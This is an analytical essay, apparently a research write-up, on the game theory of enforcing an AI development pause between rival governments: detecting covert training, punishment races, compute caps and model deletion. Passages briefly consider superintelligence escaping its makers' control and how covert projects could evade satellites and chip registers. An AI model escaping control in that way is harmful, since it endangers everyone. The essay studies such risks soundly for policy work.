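Requiring several weak signals to agree, like waiting for two bad readings, means that the race must last much longer. Suppose two independent alarms each sound in 30% of quarters when one side cheats and in 10% when nobody does. If a race began only when both sounded, the average value would rise from 0.50 to about 0.87, but both would sound in only 9% of quarters when one side cheats, so the race would have to last seven years to deter cheating. It is better to send inspectors after any weak signal and start a race only if they find cheating, because a false alarm then leads to an inspection instead of a race.

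All of this assumes that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that need to fall as algorithms improve, which would oblige the two governments to keep lowering the limit. If the requirement fell a hundredfold, a cheat could do with 100 chips what once took 10,000. Its site would shrink from a building with cooling towers to a shipping container, so *q* would fall. Searchers would also have to check many more innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Satellites and power records would lose the most effectiveness. Monitoring of registered chips would lose less, since it checks each chip individually.

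Aarne and Petrie respond to this objection by arguing that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the largest developers will stay ahead and can use their systems to defend against the rest. This is less reassuring under a pact, which stops the largest developers from using their full advantage. The AI Futures Project would let legal computing power grow while heavily restricting research on algorithms, because algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. But a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. A team working on algorithms with a few hundred chips would be hard to detect by satellite or through a chip register, so the evidence against it would come mostly from spies and whistleblowers.

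## Two models in which the threat of racing sustains a pause

An alarm deters cheating only if the other side would really start a race in response and that race would hurt the cheat. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 examine both conditions for AI rather than for cartels. Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that race for ever once either abandons restraint, and Gan models two countries that can abandon a pause if one of them cheats. Neither model includes a race that ends with a return to restraint. The calculations below that add one are illustrative extrapolations from the two models and do not come from the papers.

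### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

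There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays level or rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* earns a profit of e^(α*A* − β*B*) when its rival has capability *B*. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, so both earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount the future at rate *r*. If both develop at exactly speed *g*, they stay on the threshold and never face any risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing, and it is their version of restraint.

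One of their illustrations is easier to follow if a unit of time lasts ten years. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. The firms discount at 30% a year, safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard above the threshold is 9% a year. In the original, the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, but racing is worth the same to the two firms as it is under a constant 9%. Pacing is worth 4.00 years of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth 3.45.

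### When an endless race is a believable threat

Fudenberg and Koh state in Proposition 3 that permanent pacing is sustainable if and only if each firm values it at least as much as mutual racing at every later level of capability. A grim trigger enforces the pacing. The condition is necessary because, as noted earlier, a firm that races always gets at least the mutual-racing payoff. It is sufficient because each firm sees the other's speed at once, so a firm that cheats gains no lead and only swaps pacing for mutual racing.

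The proposition also requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − *g*)α. Otherwise a firm facing a racing rival might prefer to slow down, which would make the threat of racing empty. In the example, a firm that falls one year of progress behind where racing would have put it loses about 20% of its profit. In return, it delays its climb above the threshold by two years, because each year of racing takes it half a year further from safety. At a 9% hazard, this delay reduces its total exposure by at most 18 percentage points, so the firm does better to keep racing.

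In this example, pacing beats racing once the hazard reaches 5% a year, which is the extra profit growth that both firms would get by racing together. Racing remains the best response to a racing rival as long as the hazard is no more than 10% a year. Between 5% and 10%, the threat of an endless race is therefore credible and both firms gain from restraint. Below 5%, they gain nothing from a pact. Above 10%, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium from every starting point, but the firms don't need the threat to keep pacing, because each does best to pace if the other does.

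This is reassuring only if the hazard levels off. If the danger kept growing as AI moved further ahead of safety, it would eventually pass any ceiling, and the proof would no longer apply. The firms in the model also care about a disaster only because they would lose profits. Governments would presumably also care about the deaths, which would make pacing more attractive to them and their threat to race less credible.

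### How long a cheat can hide

In Proposition 3, the firms see everything. Proposition 4 adds a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it, and the rival does not know a model exists until it is deployed. A firm that cheats can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival responds. Its lead grows from zero at rate 1 − *g* and reaches (1 − *g*)*L* when the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but the lead remains.

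If the rival never responded, a cheat in the example would get 4.17 instead of 4.00, so deterring cheating requires some response. The threat of an endless race deters cheating only if the lag is short enough, and the limit depends heavily on the hazard. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest lag is about ten months at a hazard of 6% a year, two years at 7%, three and a half years at 8% and six years at 9%. At 10% or more, the threat works however long the lag. If AI moved ten times as fast and every rate rose in proportion, the six-year limit would fall to about seven months.

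Those figures probably make the pact look stronger than it would be, because in this version a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A government could use a secret model for cyberattacks or further AI research long before its rival saw it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators track their internal progress, which would shorten or remove the lag.

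Monitoring can also reward restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival also stops once it finds out. Until then, the firm that stopped first loses ground. Cooperation requires more transparency when scaling up is more profitable or firms are more impatient, and less when the technology is more dangerous.

### What an end date would change

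Suppose that two equally advanced firms at the safety threshold race for a time *T* after a false alarm and then return to pacing. At the end of the race, the frontier is (1 − *g*)*T* above the threshold. The firms must then pause for (1 − *g*)*T*/*g* while the threshold catches up, so they are exposed to disaster for a total of *T*/*g*. When they resume pacing, they have the same capability as they would have had without the race. They have also earned more in the meantime, so the only punishment is the risk of disaster.

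The table applies this to the example, with a hazard of 9% a year.

| Length of race | Pause needed afterwards | Chance of disaster before safety catches up | Value to each firm when the race starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 4.00 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9% | 3.71 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16% | 3.51 |
| 15 months | 15 months | 20% | 3.45 |
| No end | – | Certain in the long run | 3.45 |

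A race of just under 15 months is as harsh as one that never ends, because by then the firms are so far above the threshold that the long, risky wait for safety is worth no more to them than racing on. After any longer race, neither firm would want to stop, and the pact would collapse. Fudenberg and Koh derive the distance at which firms that are level with each other stop being willing to pause, and a bounded race would have to end before the frontier reached it. The firms' willingness to pause again therefore limits the length of the race, whereas in the quarterly example of the earlier sections only the need to deter cheating did.

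A symmetric race that follows real cheating also fails to remove the cheat's lead. Suppose a firm raced undetected for a year and gained a lead of half a year's progress. If both firms then race at full speed for the same time and pause together, they share the danger, but the cheat is still half a year ahead. Its profit stays about 5% higher than if its rival had caught up, and the rival's stays about 10% lower.

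### A catch-up race for one side

Fudenberg and Koh's own pacing strategy contains a remedy. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The firm in front chooses its best response, which may be to slow down or pause while the other closes the gap. Once they are level, both pause if they are moderately above the threshold, and pace when they reach it. This strategy uses no grim trigger, but with the profits assumed here it sustains pacing under the same condition, which in the example is a hazard of at least 5% a year.

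In one illustration, the leader is at the threshold and its rival is a year of progress behind. If the leader paces while the rival races, the gap closes in two years. If both firms then race, the leader's payoff is 3.40, less than the 3.45 it would get by racing from the start. If both then pace, its payoff is about 3.70, so it slows down. The leader gives up its advantage because both firms pace afterward, and a firm in Abreu's model accepts a harsh punishment for the same reason, that restraint follows.

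A one-sided race also adds no danger in this model, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm and the injured side only catches up to the cheat. In a real pact, this would mean the cheat halting its frontier work while inspectors watched the other side train up to the same level and stop.

However, a catch-up race works only if the cheat is willing to pause. If it is too far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because pausing would mean losing too much growth and being exposed for too long. With a constant hazard of 9% a year and no further secrecy, a cheat in the example would accept the catch-up only if it had been racing undetected for less than about ten months. If it had raced for longer, the only remaining response would be the endless race, although the threat of that race would still deter cheating at lags of up to six years. A catch-up race therefore suits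 breaches that inspectors find early.

### An agreement with a clock

The players in Gan's model are two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to pause work on new capabilities for 36 months while continuing safety research. The game covers a single review of the agreement, at which each country either keeps pausing or secretly advances.

| Outcome for a country | What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
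|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | It advances and its rival does not answer | 20% | 3.2 |
| Cooperation | Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Contested race | Both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| Waiting | It pauses while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both cooperate, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. Gan chose these values for illustration.

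When a country learns that its rival has cheated, it can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting recovers half of the control, a share worth 2. The country has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 for the greater risk to survival, a total of 0.8. The gain is larger, so the threat to restart is believable.

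Monitoring has to satisfy two conditions. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and a finding helps only if it arrives within the response window, *w*, before the cheat has secured its advantage. A cheat gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not, compared with 2.5 for complying. Deterrence therefore requires

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

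But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will monitor if that exceeds the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

At the start, the window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped, and inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding a breakout in time. But both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The window falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the pact fails, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

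That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pact to month 31.8, and doubling it makes a pact impossible from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the pact would last only until month 10.9. If both countries did equal safety research and inspectors could verify it, the pact would last until month 25.5.

Gan also tests the game with the risks in the AI Futures Project's plan, the scenario from which the model takes its timetable. There, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than answer a breakout, and no amount of monitoring can deter one at that point. Under the payoffs above, a 20% chance of survival makes the recovered control worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs alone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable,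 and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. If a full-speed race by one developer carried a 25% risk instead, the threat would be believable from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from cooperation that, at the same monitoring cost, the pact would last only until month 0.1.

### Letting the two countries return to the pause

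Gan's game has no later rounds, so a country that breaks out cannot stop, and nobody can punish it afterwards or resume the pause. Inspectors also never raise false alarms, so the model leaves out the main reason for wanting a race to end.

A simple way to make the punishment temporary is to suppose that both countries race for a while after a finding of cheating, then return to the pause. Returning lets them recover part of the 1.5 difference between cooperation and a contested race. Because the cheating country recovers it too, the punishment deters less, so inspectors need a better chance of catching cheating.

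| Part of the gain recovered by returning | Chance of a timely finding needed | Shortest workable window | Pact lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gan's game) | 32% | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| A quarter | 38% | 8.7 months | About month 12 |
| Half | 48% | 11.9 months | About two weeks in |

At the scenario's own risks, however, the end date helps. With the same values for survival and control, a contested race is worth −0.2, waiting is worth at most 0.8, and cooperation is worth about 2.7. If returning to the pause recovered a little over a third of the difference between racing and cooperating, the leader would prefer a temporary race to waiting, and its threat would be believable from the first day. That seems possible, because Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the climb in capability, which happens in the last three months of an 18-month sprint. A race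 that stopped early would avoid most of that danger. Whether a temporary race would also deter the follower depends on how dangerous a lone breakout is.

Setting an end date for the punishment thus makes the threat easier to believe but also weaker. It helps when a race is very dangerous or false findings are likely, and hurts when inspectors are slow and the race is fairly safe.

### Would a rival answer racing with racing?

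Models of the AI race differ on whether the threat of racing can sustain a pause, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much danger a second racer adds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, assume that it adds none. Two countries each choose a cautious baseline programme or an accelerated one. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either has accelerated. If *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When it is smaller, the game is a coordination game, in which each country prefers caution if it expects caution from the other.

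In both cases a country does better to accelerate when its rival does, because it will incur *c* anyway. The threat to race is therefore always believable in their one-shot game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay, reaches the same result by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Racing is then the better response to a rival's racing whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 100%. One commenter adds that if the loser's AI could also escape control, both sides would refuse to race at high enough risk.

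Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, let a country that pauses lower the danger, since it may still win safely. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. With winner-takes-all stakes and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results for two equally capable countries:

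- below a cost of about 1.6, each races even if the other pauses;
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races;
- above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The threat of a race is needed only in the lowest range, where it is also believable. This changes when one country is ahead. For a front-runner with an 88% chance of winning when both countries act alike, answering a race with a race is no longer worthwhile once the cost reaches about 1.4. The laggard, however, keeps racing against a paused front-runner until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those figures, the front-runner's threat is not believable, and the laggard would exploit that. This agrees with Gan's finding about the leader at high risk.

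Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the cost as high, so a moratorium may come to be in their own interest. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including an open letter calling for a six-month pause, an American executive order and the founding of AI safety institutes. Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow down is evidence against their claim.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) defend restraint without estimating the cost. They argue that if superintelligence could overpower any military, as people who want to race assume, it would be just as deadly to its maker if it escaped control, and rivals might attack to stop its completion. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would race only if it expected the other to, so a system for verifying compliance could prevent a race.

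Racing might also not hurt at all. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Unsafe play is the worse outcome only if the accumulated risk of disaster exceeds about 13% over the whole game. Two governments that put the risk of a short race below such a level would welcome the punishment phase.

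### When the winner takes all

A more basic objection is that nobody may be left to carry out the punishment. The forum essay quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country cannot answer a rival's finished superintelligence the way it could answer a nuclear strike: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks breaking out of a treaty would be too easy and tempting for arms control to last.

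The essay's reply to Ash is that the risk of losing control can remove the temptation. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make each side prefer a mutual pause to building alone. This reply works only if the governments share that estimate, because a government that thinks its own project is safe can still be tempted.

Abraham and colleagues' repeated game shows how large the prize would have to be for punishment to fail. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the game, and the chance that it does not arrive serves as δ. Suppose that this chance is 90% each quarter, that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, that the shared cost is 1, and that the returns in quarters without AGI are those in the first section's table. If being first is worth 8 more than being second, a two-quarter race deters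 cheating. If it is worth 40 more, the race must last three quarters. Above about 328, even an endless race does not deter cheating, because the chance of winning during the quarter of cheating outweighs any punishment that could follow.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. In his models of the United States and China, repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first each make the rivalry less stable. Only adding cumulative risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation.

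Gan partly answers the objection by including a response window, since a race can punish a breakout only if it starts before the breakout succeeds. But even with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. How much that matters depends on whether overtaking the paused leader is decisive, as Gan assumes. In the same calibration, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, at month 39.6.

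## What a burst of training would leave behind

When a price war ends, firms can put their prices back where they were. After a race, each side still has the models it trained, the knowledge its researchers gained, and its new data centres. Fudenberg and Koh account for part of this, since their firms must pause for (1 − *g*)*T*/*g* after a race until safety catches up. The quarterly example leaves it out, because a quarter of restraint is worth 1 there however many races came before. Price wars can have after-effects too, such as the full storage tanks that outlasted the oil truce of 2020, but stored oil is eventually used up, while researchers keep their knowledge of better algorithms.

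### A game that does not start afresh

The quarterly example is a repeated game, in which the players face the same choices and payoffs every period and the past matters only because they remember it. In a stochastic game, the players' actions also affect the situation, or state, they face next. *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2015) lets payoffs and available actions depend on the state. The odds of each next state depend only on the current state and actions. For an AI pact, the state would include each side's best model, its stock of chips and what its researchers know.

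This makes it harder to show that the threat of an ordinary race is credible. In a repeated game, if racing is the best reply to racing in one period, then racing in every period is an equilibrium. Goldlücke and Kranz point out that this reasoning does not carry over to stochastic games, where finding even one equilibrium can be difficult. Two governments that would answer a race with a race today might not do so once models are far more capable, so the threat has to be credible at every level of capability the race could reach.

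Theory also offers less general reassurance. In repeated games, folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Goldlücke and Kranz cite similar theorems for stochastic games, but those that allow for imperfect monitoring cover only "irreducible" games, roughly those in which play can always get back from any state to any other. Ratings on an online platform might meet this condition, because a user with a bad rating can earn a good one again. AI capability would meet it only if governments could destroy models and the knowledge of how to build them.

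A race would probably also make later cheating harder to detect, because better algorithms would let a covert project use fewer chips. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) describes games in which the odds of each public signal depend on the state as well as on the players' actions. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about a factor of three a year, with a range from two to six. At the central rate, a covert project that needed 10,000 chips before a nine-month race would need about 4,400 after it. If this lowered the chance of catching a cheat from 60% to 40%, the shortest race that deters cheating would double from nine months to eighteen, and the longer race would improve algorithms further.

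Fines avoid this problem because they transfer money from one side to the other without making anyone's models more capable. A fine in chips would lack this advantage, since it would let the recipient train faster in the next race.

### How large a burst would be

A training run that starts when the alarm sounds may not finish before the race ends. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and algorithms keep arriving in the meantime. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though the uncertainty runs from 2025 to 2029. The same trend implies that a frontier run in late 2026 would take about seven months. A one-quarter race would therefore end in the middle of a run unless developers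 used many more chips at once. A three-quarter race would leave time for one run of almost the longest useful length. A developer could also save a half-trained model when the race ended and resume training it later.

The best-known measure of what AI models can do is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, one quarter of racing would multiply it by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, and three quarters would multiply it by about 4.8, raising a one-day horizon to nearly five days.

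Recent progress may be faster. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research and none of it to faster growth in computing power. If time horizons sped up by the same factors, three quarters of racing would multiply them by about 23 (range 8 to more than 100). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

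This finding makes the state even more important. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the models left over from one race will speed up the next, even if both sides stop adding chips.

All these multiples come with caveats. In May 2026 METR called its readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute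 range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so this matters less for current models, which already handle tasks lasting hours.

More basically, the tasks may not resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. AI also did poorly in METR's own new tests of work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A burst might therefore produce far better coding without a matching improvement in deciding what to research.

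### Chips that pile up during restraint

The old trend could also understate the progress a burst would make, because chips may accumulate while the pact holds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on agreements, models this effect for a single laboratory. The laboratory starts with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and tries to reach one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is developing anything. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, and also as the models improve.

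The paper studies one pause followed by a full climb. The table applies the paper's formulas to races that stop after a fixed time, assuming that the pact keeps both sides at the bottom of the climb until the alarm sounds.

| Restraint before the race | Computing power when the race starts | Share of the climb done in 3 months | In 6 months | In 9 months | Time to finish the climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
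| None | 1× | 4% | 10% | 18% | 18 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 9% | 23% | 48% | 11 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 20% | 73% | All of it | 6.5 months |
| 30 months | 32× | 32% | All of it | All of it | 5 months |

The same nine-month race covers less than a fifth of the climb if the alarm sounds immediately, but all of it if the alarm sounds after two years. In the quarterly example, the first alarm comes after ten quarters on average, which corresponds to the last row of the table. A pact that fixed only the length of the race would therefore permit a larger burst each year the pact lasted. The table's growth rate is an assumption, and a pact that also limited chip production would slow the effect.

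A faster rise in AI capability is not always more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how much capability increases. A laboratory with more chips spends less time at each dangerous level, so it builds up less of the first danger. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the rise lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. But this assumes that moving twice as fast doesn't make each step more dangerous. That assumption looks weakest in the case that matters here, two governments racing after an alarm, because they would have less time to test each model before building the next.

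### Slowing down by accident

Suppose capability does not grow while both sides show restraint. With the false alarms in the quarterly example, the two sides race for an average of nine months in every 39. If the time horizon doubles every four months of racing, it doubles about once every 17 months over the life of the pact, even though neither side ever cheats. The pact was meant to be a pause, but it produces a slowdown, which might still be worth having. Over ten years the horizon would grow about 120-fold, compared with about a billion-fold under uninterrupted racing at the same rate, though the second figure mainly shows that extending such a trend over so long a period can mean little.

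The danger of racing also accumulates. If each quarter of racing carried a 2% chance of a disaster that ends everything for both sides, spending 23% of the time racing would create about a 17% chance of disaster over ten years, compared with 55% if the two sides raced throughout. The 2% figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured this risk. The danger is also part of the punishment, so including it in the quarterly example makes a two-quarter race long enough to deter cheating, which lowers the ten-year risk to about 13%.

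Those figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends with the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lasts until safety catches up. If safety advances at half of full speed, each race of three quarters is followed by three more quarters of exposure, and the 17% rises to about 31%.

A second alarm may sound before the recovery is over. In the model's example, the firms stop being willing to pause once they are about seven and a half months of progress ahead of safety, and a nine-month race puts them four and a half months ahead. In the quarterly example, there is a 10% chance that the next alarm comes after only one quarter of recovery. Another nine-month race would then bring the firms almost exactly to their limit, and a longer one would never end. The pact would need to shorten or postpone the second race, and either would weaken the threat of punishment during the recovery.

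Returning to restraint could even increase risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause early in the climb lowers risk because safety research protects every later model, but the benefit shrinks as capability rises. After month 15.9 of a full-speed climb, roughly three fifths of the way up, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases total risk. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little of the climb remains for the research to protect. According to the table, a six-month race after two years of restraint would pass that point. But this result depends on danger ending once the laboratory reaches the top. If the most capable systems remain dangerous, stopping short of them is worth more.

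### Rewarding the stronger side

A symmetrical race could still change the two sides' relative positions. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace when both have the same capability, and 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader tightened its security during a race, the follower would lose much of that progress. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would increase the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to about 15.

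A lasting gain from a race can offset the punishment. In the quarterly example, each side loses about 2.24 from a race lasting three quarters. Suppose the race also left A with an advantage over B worth 0.13 in every later quarter. With δ = 0.95, that advantage is worth about 2.24 when the race begins, so A loses nothing overall and has no reason to fear an alarm. If the advantage is larger, A would welcome an alarm. If A's gain comes at B's expense, B loses roughly twice as much as before, so the threat deters B too much and A too little.

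Aarne and Petrie suggest judging an agreement by how much the first country to defect can improve its chance of winning the race. The same test applies to the punishment. A bounded race should leave both sides' chances of winning about where they were before anybody cheated, but a race in which each side uses all its chips could change them a lot.

### A race that cannot end

Returning to the old limits would mean little if a race had produced AI that could improve its successors without human help, or that gave one government a decisive military lead, because neither could be reversed. Each race brings AI closer to such a threshold. Suppose the ceiling is five doublings of the time horizon below the threshold. With a four-month doubling time, two nine-month races would use up four and a half of those doublings, and a third would cross the threshold. In the quarterly example, the third alarm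 comes after nine years on average. With a two-month doubling time, the second race would cross the threshold.

Estimates of the real distance vary widely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on METR's report about Anthropic, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months but said it was not confident of this. Naam's data and the failure of AI-designed evaluations suggest a longer wait, at least if self-improvement needs research judgement. Two governments would probably also disagree about the distance and about how many races they could risk.

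Near the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the governments would still race. If both would, the threat of a bounded race becomes a threat of permanent racing, which deters cheating more strongly. If the leader would rather hold back than cross the threshold, as Gan's leader does when a race is very dangerous, it won't respond to the next alarm. Cheating is then advantageous near the threshold, and both sides know it. Because they expect renewed cooperation not to last, the promise of it does less to make earlier punishments bearable.

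### Capping the computing power

The most direct remedy is to limit how much computing power each side may use during the race, as well as how long it may race. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a suitable rule, under which a laboratory coming out of a pause gives research only the computing power it would have had if the pause had never happened, and uses the rest to serve customers. Every milestone then arrives later by exactly the length of the pause. Under this rule, a first nine-month race covers 18% of the climb whether the alarm sounds in the first month or after two and a half years.

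The restriction becomes severe as chips accumulate. In the paper's scenario, research at full speed uses half of all computing power. After a year of restraint, the rule would allow research to use only 12.5%, and after 30 months about 1.6%. Inspectors would have to confirm that the rest was not being used for research, even though the punishment began because someone doubted the inspections.

How well a cap works also depends on how much AI progress depends on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as a product of computing power and algorithms, and assumes that the experiments that improve algorithms need computing power too. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If so, a cap would slow almost all AI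 progress. The paper sets aside the possibility that software improves itself without more hardware, but METR's finding about Anthropic makes that possibility harder to ignore. A cap would at least have to count the chips that run AI research assistants as well as those that train new models.

A cap weakens deterrence where danger is part of the penalty. If it cut the risk of disaster from 2% to 0.5% per quarter of racing, the shortest race that deters cheating would lengthen from two quarters to three. But the ten-year risk would fall from about 13% to under 5%, which is a good trade. A cap set at the same absolute amount for both countries would also restore deterrence against the stronger side by removing the advantage of having more chips, though that side would have the most reason to object.

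### Sealing or deleting the models

The two governments could also agree to delete the models they train during the punishment phase. There seems to be no published analysis of this idea for a pact between states. Deletion would remove the danger of keeping a powerful model in use and reduce the stronger side's gain. If the agreement also covered models the cheat had trained in secret, it would reduce the cheat's lead, which an ordinary race leaves intact.

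Deleting the models would not undo the research. At Epoch AI's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, a country that deleted a model after a nine-month race could retrain it with about 44% of the computing power it would have needed before the race. Inspectors also could not be sure that a model was gone, because it is a set of files, and a government that suspected its rival of hiding a copy would want to hide one too. Governments might find it easier to accept a sealed store under joint guard, because each side could recover its models if the pact collapsed. But a side that broke into the store would regain in a day models that had taken months to build.

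Deletion alone makes the punishment harsher but the threat less credible, because a government that must destroy its results would rather save the money and let its rival race alone. As in Abreu's stick-and-carrot scheme, governments would need a later reward for carrying out the punishment. The shutdown of commercial AI services described earlier would impose a similar loss without anyone training a dangerous model.

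### Racing in safer work

Restricting the race to less dangerous work has the opposite problem. If the work is safe and useful, both sides gain from it, so the race punishes nobody and would not deter any government from cheating. Safety research is the clearest case. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

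It could still be part of a harsher package. The paper considers a laboratory that spends a year on safety research alone and then develops more capable models under the cap described above, with all its spare computing power going to safety instead of customers. On the paper's central estimate of how productive safety research is, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%. Customers get nothing until month 30, and the value of services over five years drops by 13%. A race on these terms would cost both sides revenue while reducing the danger. As with the shutdown, it is uncertain whether the loss would be large enough to deter a bid for dominance. Inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research, which the paper notes is harder than telling training from running models day to day. A government could therefore use the safety allowance to keep racing after its rival had stopped.

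## Keeping a punishment from being skipped or from running on

After an alarm, the two governments might agree to skip the race, which would make the threat empty. Or they might start it, fail to stop on the agreed day, and end up in the permanent race that the fixed end was supposed to prevent.

### Why both sides would rather skip it

Farrell and Maskin doubt that players who can talk after a breach would carry out a punishment that hurts the injured party as well as the cheat. The players made their agreement because they thought cooperation could last, and one breach doesn't show that it can't. So they have good reason to overlook the breach and keep cooperating, even if they had agreed to punish it.

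Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it could lead to, including any stage of any punishment, is worse for both sides than another such situation. They compare situations by what the rest of the agreement is worth to each side from that point on. Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same condition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

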